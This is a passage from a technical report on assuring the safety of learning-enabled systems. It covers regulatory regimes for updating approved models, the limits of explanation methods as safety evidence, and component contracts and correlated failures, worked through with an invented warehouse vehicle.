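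| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | Training on new clothing may make the detector worse at finding crouching workers, so the protocol tests them separately |

To update the model, the manufacturer first checks that the authorised description covers the change, then follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it and record the results without a new submission. If it fails, the old version stays in use. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* notes that changes outside the authorised plan still need FDA review. The invented detector's makers could retrain it for winter coats under their plan, but not adapt it for outdoor use in rain.

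Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in 2020, is an early example. The software guides people as they move an ultrasound probe, to help them take usable images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for medical AI, the FDA singled out the manufacturer's predetermined plan for future modifications. The device shows that planning modifications in advance was workable before the present guidance existed, but one authorisation can't show whether such plans keep later versions safe.

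EASA's proposal excludes learning in use on principle, but the FDA allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically. In practice, the plan's three parts are easier to write for some kinds of learning than for others. A braking estimate that stays between 80% and 120% of its factory value would be easy to describe and test in advance. A plan for a policy that explores would be much harder to write, because nobody can list the behaviours it might acquire.

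Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the method but not every result, so much depends on the protocol, which the manufacturer writes before seeing the new data. A reviewer should check whether the protocol limits the chance of error over the whole series of updates and how often it lets the manufacturer reuse its test data.

US law addresses one way that performance could decline from one product to the next. In a 510(k) application, a company compares its device with one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes. Small losses from the changes therefore can't lower the standard for the next company's product. The rule doesn't prevent the same gradual decline, called bio-creep, across updates to one manufacturer's own device.

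A plan also helps only if someone notices that the model needs changing. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examines reporting on FDA-cleared AI devices and argues that trustworthiness is not fixed at approval, because patients, data and patterns of use change. It recommends that manufacturers report what they can do when performance declines, including recalibrating and updating the model.

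### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in many sectors. Before selling such a system, its provider completes a conformity assessment to show that it meets them. Depending on the product, the provider does this itself or involves an independent body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

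The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act doesn't divide the description into three parts. It requires a detailed account of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

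Providers have to decide whether an unplanned update "affects compliance". Retraining may change every weight in a detector and raise its average score, yet make it worse at finding partly hidden people. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines would be most useful if they made providers check results for each condition, since neither the number of changed weights nor the average score shows whether the system is still safe.

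A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by retraining it for a new purpose, takes on the provider's obligations. But it may not have the original training data, the hidden test set or the records needed to meet them.

Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. If the hypothetical detector retrained on frames it had labelled itself, the team could break the loop by using labels from an overhead camera, but not by simply recording that it had considered feedback.

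### When the AI Act applies, and to which products

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies among the reasons for the postponement.

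The transition could discourage updates. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* describes an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which lasts until their design changes significantly. The firm noted in June 2026 that the exemption still referred to systems sold before 2 August 2026, even though the duties themselves would take effect later. Whichever date applies, the owner of an old model may leave a known fault unfixed to avoid a redesign that would bring the whole system under the new rules.

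The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that only makes deliveries more efficient doesn't have one. The invented vehicle's camera detector would have a safety function because the vehicle relies on it to stop for people. The vehicle's makers also couldn't claim the relief for its navigation policy by calling it automation, because White & Case describe the relief as applying where a failure creates no health or safety risk, and a navigation failure could create one.

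But the AI Act would not govern the invented vehicle directly. The Act lists regulated products in two sections. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, which includes aircraft and cars, the EU has to write corresponding requirements into each sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

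A driverless warehouse vehicle sold in the EU would therefore come under the 2023 machinery regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer could let the navigation policy learn a better route, but not a shorter safe distance from people. An independent body must also assess machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This wording clearly covers online learning, but it fits a frozen model less well, because the model's behaviour came from training and no longer evolves.

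### Road vehicles and industrial systems

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements two standards, one on faults in a car's electronics and software and the other on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. A detector that misses white overalls falls under the second, since nothing in it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in general, but its detailed advice on datasets and testing suits offline supervised learning best. It also requires the manufacturer to check field data against the assumptions in its safety argument during operation, and to reassess the model when it changes.

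UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, lets developers use any technology, including any kind of learning. Its central requirement is a safety case, which an independent assessor reviews. Developers must show that changes to learned behaviour after deployment do not compromise safety. They also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the invented vehicle, one indicator could be the number of times the laser scanner finds a person whom the camera detector missed. A rise in that number would cast doubt on the claimed detection rate, even if no vehicle had hit anyone.

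Because of this flexibility, a developer that wants to use online learning has no fixed test to pass, and two assessors might accept different evidence. Aviation's narrower scope avoids much of this uncertainty by excluding the difficult cases.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 applies functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, to AI in industry. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by how fully it can meet existing functional-safety standards rather than by training signal. Class I technology can meet them. Class II technology can't meet them fully, but engineers can find extra measures to make up the difference. No such measures are known for Class III. The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects how often a safety function has to act.

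That distinction could simplify updates to the invented vehicle. If a conventional laser scanner and brake prevent collisions, the navigation policy is outside the safety function, so its makers can change it without repeating the brake tests. They must still show that the new policy doesn't trigger the brake more often than the safety argument allows. If the camera detector also decides when to brake, every update to it changes part of the safety function.

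| Sector and text | Kinds of learning | Learning in use | How to change an approved model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation: NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised | Barred | Retrain offline, then make a controlled and documented change | Proposal; comments closed in March |
| Aviation: first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised only | Excluded | Qualify the new version | Draft; publication due on 31 December |
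| US medical devices: FDA guidance | No restriction | Possible under an authorised plan | Follow the plan, or make a new submission | Final since August 2025 |
| EU high-risk systems: AI Act | No restriction | Allowed, with a duty to control feedback loops | New assessment after a substantial modification; planned changes are exempt | Law; duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU machinery: 2023 regulation | No restriction | Allowed if it can't create a hazardous situation | New assessment after an unplanned change that adds enough risk to need new protection | Law; due to apply from January 2027 |
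| Driverless vehicles: UL 4600 | No restriction | Allowed if the safety case supports it | Revise the safety case and its evidence | Published standard |

### Barring online learning and the cost of slow approval

EASA says its limits let innovation develop within manageable boundaries. The technical case for them is strong. Test results apply to one set of parameters, and freezing the model makes it clear which set that is. If 200 vehicles each learned from their own trips, they would have 200 different policies after the first night, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the others. After an accident, investigators would need to recover the exact parameters the vehicle was using at the time. A repair to one policy might not work on the rest.

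Slow approval also carries risks, because a fault stays in service while the manufacturer waits. Suppose a known fault in the invented detector causes one near miss a week across the fleet, and a corrected version needs 12 weeks of review. Waiting costs 12 near misses. Now suppose the makers could release the correction at once, with a 10% chance that it contains a worse fault that causes 20 near misses a week. If they noticed after three weeks and restored the old version for the other nine, the expected number over the 12 weeks would be

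0.1 × (3 × 20 + 9 × 1) = 6.9

If they took ten weeks to notice, it would be

0.1 × (10 × 20 + 2 × 1) = 20.2

With these figures, immediate release is better only if the makers would notice a bad update within about 5.7 weeks. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for faster approval. The makers could also keep the old version and lower the vehicle's top speed during the review. If that prevented three-quarters of the near misses, waiting would lead to only three. A hospital may have no equivalent measure, because withdrawing a flawed diagnostic tool also takes away the help it gives to other patients.

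Developers can correct software quickly without online learning. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted how it would move. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. US federal rules did not require approval before the update, and engineers released a version that they could identify and test. Under a predetermined plan, a manufacturer could work almost as quickly, using pass marks that a regulator had seen beforehand.

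Online learning has a clearer advantage when conditions change faster than new versions can be released. A wet patch on the floor, for example, may lengthen the hypothetical vehicle's stopping distance for an hour, and the vehicle should then adjust its estimate of braking strength within the tested range. If a learned component makes that estimate, a complete ban on learning in operation would prohibit the adjustment as well as a policy that freely tries new actions near workers. A better rule would allow changes within limits that the makers had already tested and require a new release for anything beyond them.

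## Explanations as safety evidence

A model can pass its release test for the wrong reasons. If the invented vehicle's camera detector recognises workers mainly by their high-visibility jackets, it will score well only while everyone in view is wearing one. Engineers look for such flaws by using explanation tools to estimate which inputs, training examples or goals led to an output.

How good an explanation has to be depends on its use. A developer looking for a fault can work with an unreliable tool, because they can easily check each lead by editing the jacket out of the image and running the detector again. But engineers who claim in a safety case that the detector doesn't depend on jackets have to show that their tool would have revealed any such dependence. An operator needs an explanation that arrives in time to act on and leads to better decisions.

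### EASA's two kinds of explainability

EASA divides explanations by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want technical detail and have time to study it. It includes recording enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs, its outputs and the user's responses. Operational explainability is for the pilot, controller or maintenance engineer using the system. Explanations for these users should be clear, relevant, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. According to mefby, the proposed third issue of the concept paper keeps this division.

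In EASA's example, a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. The invented vehicle takes about two seconds to stop from top speed, so a supervisor could use an explanation of an emergency stop only to decide whether to restart the vehicle.

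EASA gives developers plenty of advice on the detail and timing of explanations but only one sentence on their validity. There it tells developers to ensure that explanations are valid, without suggesting how.

### Attribution and the choice of baseline

Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

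credit for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

Suppose a toy detector has two inputs, j for a visible jacket and l for visible legs, each between 0 and 1. Its score is

F = min(1, j + l)

For a worker with both in full view, the score is 1. Slightly reducing either input leaves it at 1, so the plain gradient is zero for both, as if neither mattered. Along the path from a baseline of j = 0 and l = 0, the score rises with each input for the first half and then stays flat. Each input gets a credit of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two credits add up to the full difference in score.

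These credits describe the difference from the baseline, not the effect of taking off the jacket. If the worker took it off, the score would still be 1, because the legs alone give that score. The credits also depend on the choice of baseline: if it already includes the legs, the jacket's credit falls from 0.5 to zero.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) applies a related method called DeepLIFT, which also compares an input with a baseline, to a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to reinsert it urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient remains at risk of pneumonia. Averaged over the dataset, the most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation,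 the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. The ranking agreed with clinicians' expectations and with published evidence.

That agreement is useful, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in what the network has learned. The baseline combined the lowest recorded value of every input, which probably describes no real patient. Averaging across patients can also hide a group for whom age matters a great deal. Doctors set the ventilator's mode and one of the pressures, so the network's predictions may partly depend on signs that a doctor has already begun to prepare the patient for removal of the tube. The ranking would look just as sensible if they did.

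### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change that would reverse the output:

minimise distance(x, x′) so that the model's decision for x′ differs from its decision for x

Jia and colleagues used DiCE, a tool that looks for several different counterfactuals with plausible values. The table shows its results for a 78-year-old patient. A score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue.

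| | Actual patient | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of breathing unaided | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Pressure left in the lungs after each breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other inputs changed | | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

At least five of the 25 inputs changed in each of the three examples. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust for this patient, but add that one patient isn't enough to show that it is robust in general. Even for this patient, the search could have missed a smaller set of changes with the same effect. The team could have tried changing the breathing test alone.

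A counterfactual also describes the model, not the patient. Changing the record to "passed" would lower the score without strengthening the patient's lungs. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest using counterfactuals to draw a doctor's attention to relevant facts, and leaving treatment decisions to the doctor.

### From a suspicious example to a safety argument

The same team used explanations to decide which patients to train on. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too soon. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test case that only the second network got right. Influence functions estimate how the error on a test case would change if a given training example counted slightly more. Of the 15 training examples estimated to be most harmful for this case, three came from patients who had needed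 the tube again, so the team left that group out.

The medical reason for excluding these patients is better than the statistical one. If they made up a fifth of the training data, any 15 examples would include about three of them by chance. The team also found that more of the influential examples from this group were harmful than helpful, but again for a single test case, which it had chosen because the network trained on the smaller set got it right. Comparing the two networks' errors on many new patients would provide stronger evidence.

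In the resulting safety argument, explanations support three claims: that the choice of training data respects the safety requirement, that the model is robust, and that it relies on medically sensible inputs. The argument also needs separate evidence that the data are good and the software is correct, but Jia and colleagues don't develop those two parts. They conclude that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety on their own, and that clinical trials will often be needed as well.

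### Explaining a policy over several steps

A navigation policy's reasons may lie in what it expects to happen later. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, followed a policy through a whole flight. It steers a simulated aircraft across a 40-mile square, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle, by turning five degrees left, turning five degrees right or flying straight on. At each step, they calculated

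∂Q_max / ∂s

which is the sensitivity of the best action's estimated value to each of six inputs. In one sample flight, the zone's coordinates mattered most between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. The distance to the target dominated from step 200 to the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The chart doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The no-fly zone never moves in the environment described, so the network had no chance to learn what a different position would mean. A direct test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft avoids it. The formula also explains the value of the best action rather than why the policy chooses it over the others. Suppose turning left is worth 10 + 5z and turning right is worth 9 + 5z, where z is some input. The best action's value has a sensitivity of 5 to z, but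 the policy turns left whatever z is.

Splitting the reward into its parts explains a choice more directly, because expected totals add up in the same way as rewards do. Suppose the invented vehicle approaches a blind corner:

slow down: 8.0 for delivery − 0.5 for near misses = 7.5

keep going: 9.0 for delivery − 2.0 for near misses = 7.0

The vehicle gives up 1.0 in delivery reward to avoid 1.5 in expected penalties. An engineer can see this trade-off, but both figures are the network's own estimates, and the engineer cannot tell from them whether the true penalty for continuing is 2 or 20.

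Some systems can record their actual reasoning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a planner that logs each conflict it predicts, the strategy it selects from a ranked list and the resulting change of plan, so that controllers can replay its decisions step by step. The log is faithful because the planner reaches its decisions through these steps, which a neural policy does not have.

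### The explainable air traffic control agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* explores what it would take to explain a neural policy to the people responsible for it. The policy was trained in a digital twin of UK airspace, has only about 8,320 parameters, and recommends turns and changes of altitude. The case study describes a hypothetical trial with live traffic, in which the policy stays frozen and a human controller accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation. The real agent is still in simulation.

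A controller has seconds to understand why the agent recommends turning an aircraft. A contrastive explanation might help, such as that the agent recommends a left turn because another aircraft is closing from the right, and would not have done so if that aircraft had been five nautical miles further away. Developers need to see which parts of the reward shaped the policy, and regulators need evidence tied to the standards that human controllers meet.

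A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. A sudden drop in this estimate could warn the controller of trouble, but less expected reward doesn't necessarily mean less safety, so the trial would have to establish how the two are related. The critic also doesn't choose actions after training, so splitting its estimate into parts shows what outcome it predicts, which may not explain why the policy chose an action.

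The case study proposes four lines of argument: analysing the reward, testing whether explanations overload controllers, monitoring the agent in use, and giving named people the authority to stop the trial. Only the first concerns why the agent behaves as it does. The other three limit the harm if the explanations are poor. This seems prudent, because a policy that pursues a badly chosen reward can be dangerous even if its explanations are perfectly accurate.

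### Testing faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drives the model's output. One common test deletes the inputs with the most credit and measures how much the output changes. In the toy detector, deleting the jacket changes nothing, so this test would give a low score to a correctly calculated credit of 0.5. Blanking out part of a photograph also creates an image unlike any in training, and the model may react to the blank patch.

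Another test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. Jia and colleagues report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, passed this test and a similar one with randomised data. A later comparison using other measures rated Grad-CAM among the most reliable methods but did not find gradients especially reliable. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tests, so a safety case has to justify the test as well as the explanation method.

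Some explanation tools approximate the network with a simpler model, and developers measure how often the two agree. A high average rate of agreement can hide disagreements in the cases that matter, such as workers in white overalls, just as a detector's high test score can hide its errors in those cases.

A more convincing test for a safety claim is to train a model to have a known habit and see whether people can find it. The invented vehicle's engineers could train copies of the detector to depend on jackets, floor markings or a particular camera's tint, then give the explanation tool to people who don't know which habit is present. Even if they found all 20 of 20 trained habits, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar habits they would miss would be 14%.

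To test an explanation's stability, engineers can add noise too faint to affect the model's output and check that the credit assigned to each part of the image barely changes. Tools that rely on random sampling also need several runs on the same image. A stable explanation can still be wrong every time, so stability doesn't replace the other tests.

### Do explanations improve human decisions?

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents handle simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the plans of all aircraft together. Neither agent had learned its behaviour. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant and showed Falcon's plans.

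The controllers used this to find faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or a nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers thought it irrelevant. They found Hawk's behaviour easier to follow than Falcon's, but still thought Hawk fell short as a controller. Procter and colleagues present these findings as preliminary. They did not count right and wrong decisions, so the study supports using such displays to find faults, but doesn't show that the displays make live traffic safer.

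In a maritime study, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a collision-avoidance system liked explanations that compared its proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but reported a higher workload. According to the paper, some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty. One participant found that the alternatives made it easier to accept a manoeuvre, which is a benefit only if the manoeuvre is right.

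The measured effects of explanations on people's decisions are discouraging. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that people working with AI did better than the AI alone, but that explaining individual predictions brought no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. In a study with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system performed. The review adds that results are often inconsistent across user studies.

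Small studies can easily miss real effects. If 60 people each make one decision, half of them with explanations, and about 70% of the decisions are correct, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 23 percentage points.

An average can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose supervisors of the invented vehicle decide whether to accept its advice to restart after a stop, and 5% of the advice is wrong:

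| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 45% |
| Correct decisions overall | 79.5% | 88.3% |

The supervisors make more correct decisions overall, but they also accept 50% more wrong restarts. A trial therefore has to include enough wrong advice to measure separately how often supervisors accept it. EASA points out that a good explanation may need to reduce trust, for example when it reveals a malfunction.

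### The explanation tool as a component that can fail

According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a requirement for an explanation must specify who needs it, in what context, in what form and in how much detail, and how engineers will check it. For the invented vehicle, such a requirement might read: "Within three seconds of an unexpected stop, the shift supervisor sees a camera image with an outline around the object that caused the stop. In at least 95% of staged stops, removing the outlined object lets the vehicle continue."

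Engineers can then analyse the tool's failures as they would for any other part.

| Failure | Possible effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the wrong object | Developers correct something harmless and close the fault report | Tests with planted habits; confirm each finding by changing the scene |
| Explains an older version of the model | An investigator blames the wrong cause | Store the model's version with every explanation |
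| Makes a wrong output look convincing | The supervisor restarts the vehicle towards a person | User trials that include wrong outputs |
| Arrives late | The supervisor decides without it | Measure the longest delay on the real computer |
| Takes processing time from the detector | The vehicle brakes late | A separate computer, or a fixed limit on the tool's share |

The last failure shows that even a tool nobody relies on can create a hazard.

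SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project, tried to build explanation into the whole development process for cars, trains and spacecraft. Its lifecycle, *AI-FSM* (2024), extends the familiar V-shaped process with the steps that AI needs. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls this approach "explainability by design", because developers consider explanations from the start instead of adding them to a finished model.

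CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, the project's report on its first 18 months, describes three checks on whether to trust a prediction. The first looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system that learned only to identify people. The second tests whether the model is reliable even on familiar inputs, and the third tests whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap. These checks are more like runtime monitors than explanations of a model's reasons, but a machine can act on their results immediately.

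By March 2024, the partners had met almost all their requirements for that stage and moved their case studies to the target computer. CORDIS also reports a positive outside assessment of the lifecycle. This is evidence that engineers can follow the process and run the software, but it doesn't show what share of errors the checks catch.

### Different kinds of learning and stale explanations

| Kind of learning | What developers need to know | Main difficulty |
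|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Which parts of the input produced the output | A sensible-looking region may not be the cause |
| Semi-supervised | Which training labels led to a mistake, and whether a person or a model assigned them | Teacher and student may share the same bad habit |
| Unsupervised | Which part of a scene raised the anomaly score | There is no right answer to compare, except in staged faults |
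| Reinforcement learning | What the policy expects to gain and lose over the following steps | The expectations may be wrong |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Which recorded trips support the chosen action | There may be only two |
| Online learning | Which version acted, and what has changed since | Explanations go out of date |

An explanation can become false even when the output stays the same. Suppose a detector's score is 0.8l + 0.2j before an update and 0.3l + 0.7j afterwards, where l again stands for legs and j for a jacket. A worker with both in view scores 1 before and after the update. For a worker without a jacket, the update lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now misses them. Anyone relying on the old explanation would still think the jacket had little effect on the score.

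Jia and colleagues therefore tell developers to regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. If a component learns every night, developers would also have to test the explanation tool every night. Users' knowledge of the system also becomes outdated. EASA counts what users learn about a system during their own training as a form of explanation, since they later use it to interpret what the system does. After an update, a pilot may confidently misinterpret the new model's behaviour by assuming it works like the old one.

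In its guidance on reusing models, EASA expects developers who move an approved model to another airport to re-examine the explanation methods. If only the computer changes, EASA expects the methods to stay the same. This is reasonable when the calculations stay identical, but less so when the new computer stores the weights less precisely.

### Should safety-critical systems exclude opaque models?

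The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Jia and colleagues summarise her argument that an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the original model. Other critics object that such explanations describe a model's behaviour without showing that the behaviour is right.

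The ventilator study shows how a ban might harm patients. Given a random pair of patients, one ready to come off the ventilator and one not, the neural network ranked the ready patient higher about 92% of the time. For logistic regression, the best readable model, the figure was 83%. Rejecting the network could therefore lead clinicians to remove more breathing tubes at the wrong time. Jia and colleagues would prefer the readable model if the two performed similarly. Otherwise, they would weigh performance against explainability and record their reasons in the safety case.

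Deciding which models to ban would also be hard. Falcon contains no learned policy, yet controllers struggled to follow it, and even a readable formula may be too complex for anyone to understand if it has hundreds of inputs. Hawk was easy to follow and still made poor decisions, so readability helps people find faults but doesn't remove them.

The opposite view is that good test results and monitoring can be enough, even if nobody can explain individual outputs. This works best where engineers can measure the failure rate and an independent safeguard can prevent harm. For example, the makers of the invented vehicle may not need to explain every turn chosen by its navigation policy if a laser scanner and a separately tested brake keep the vehicle away from people. EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context, and warns that merely placing a person "in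 the loop" is not enough.

The case for a readable model is much stronger for tasks like sepsis treatment, where past records are weak evidence about a new policy and no simple fallback is safe. For such tasks, a developer who wants to use an opaque model should first have to show that it does better on new patients than the best readable one.

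## Keeping one safety case valid for a system with several learned parts

A change can make other evidence obsolete besides explanations. The invented vehicle combines a camera detector, an anomaly detector and a navigation policy with a laser scanner, a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. Changing any one of these parts can weaken the evidence about another, even if the other part stays the same. To work out which evidence a change affects, the makers need to know what each part relies on.

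### What each part assumes and guarantees

The claim "the vehicle stops at least half a metre short of people" is about the whole system. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides such a claim by giving each part a contract, which states what the part assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Working lights, a clean lens, a camera one metre above the floor | Reports a person between 4 and 2.5 metres away in at least 95% of frames, to within 0.2 metres |
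| Braking software | At least one report before the person is 2.5 metres away; a dry floor | Stops the vehicle at least half a metre short |
| Navigation policy | Positions accurate to 0.2 metres and at most 0.1 seconds old | Needs the fallback controller on at most one trip in 100 |

Engineers then check that every assumption matches either another part's guarantee or a condition of the operating domain. Here they would find a gap, because the braking software needs one report in time but the detector guarantees detection in only a share of frames. The detector's contract therefore also needs a limit on consecutive misses.

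*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as a pair of logical formulas, A for the assumption and G for the guarantee. A run of the system satisfies the contract if

A ⇒ G

is true, which means that G holds or A does not. A part therefore satisfies its contract in every run where its assumption fails. If the warehouse lights were out on a tenth of trips and the detector missed everyone on those trips, it could still satisfy its contract 100% of the time. Engineers have to report how often A holds as well.

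*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a learned part report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the next part doesn't treat a guess as a fact. It also recommends that engineers give contracts version numbers and update them along with the model and its data. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't include a tool.

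One guarantee for the whole operating domain may be too coarse. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions and updates it with field data. If the software assigns an 80% probability to fog, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear air. The paper tests this on a detector that found 65% of the people in a large set of driving images, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

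Herd and colleagues classify the foggy case as one where the detector's performance looks adequate but the data are scarce, which seems too generous. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, so even this small sample shows that the detector does worse in fog.

### Why success rates can't simply be multiplied

Contracts help engineers combine guarantees, but not the probabilities attached to them. If two parts each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail on the same input is

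p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each of two parts has a failure probability p of one in 1,000. If their failures are uncorrelated, both fail on one in a million inputs. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 11 in a million. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 in a million, so the second part would catch only 40% of the first part's failures.

Separately trained networks can still make highly correlated errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks with different data, designs and starting weights. The correlation between their errors was still 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on small photographs. These were simple networks that made many mistakes, so the figures may not carry over to a modern detector.

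Proving that a correlation is low takes as much data as testing the pair directly. To support a joint failure rate of one in a million, engineers would have to show that ρ is no more than about 0.001. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3.8 million images by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. A direct test of the pair needs 3 million under the zero-failure bound.

Multiplication can err in either direction. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives figures for two steps that each fail about 5% of the time:

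| Question | If independent | With the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does at least one step fail? | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Do both steps fail? | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The first question applies when every part has to work. The invented vehicle, for example, needs both a correct position from the detector and a sensible action from the policy. The second applies to backups such as the laser scanner, where assuming that failures are independent makes the system look almost seven times safer than it is. Without evidence about correlation, engineers can make cautious estimates by adding the failure rates of parts that must all work, and by assuming that a pair of backups fails as often as the more reliable of the two.

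To claim more for a backup, a safety case must give a physical reason why the backup would fail independently of the main channel. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, describes two channels with separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. Fog, snow and sand can still blind both. At least one channel is expected to detect such weather and raise a fault, and the study assumes independence only when no such fault is present. Separate hardware doesn't prevent two networks from learning the same errors, so the networks still need to be tested together.

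### Fitting a new camera

Suppose the example vehicle's camera goes out of production and the replacement has a wider lens. A person's distance in metres was 600/y with the old camera and is 480/y with the new one, where y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the person's feet.

If nobody corrected the software, it would read 2.5 metres when y was 240 and the person was 2 metres away. The vehicle needs 1.8 metres to stop, so it would stop 0.2 metres from the person instead of half a metre. Correcting the formula fixes this, but y at 4 metres is now 120, so the 0.2-metre allowance for distance errors corresponds to only 5 pixels instead of 7. A detector that met the old requirement may fail the new one with the same weights.

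According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure after changes such as sensor replacement. To decide which evidence a change affects, the makers could use a scheme from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems. Each item of evidence has a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is. After a change, the item is unaffected, needs review by a person, needs retesting, or becomes invalid. A major change to a critical component makes the evidence invalid, but the same change to a peripheral one requires only a review.

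The table shows how these four effects apply to the new camera if the makers trained the policy on driving records and then in a simulator.

| Evidence | What falls | What survives | Work triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
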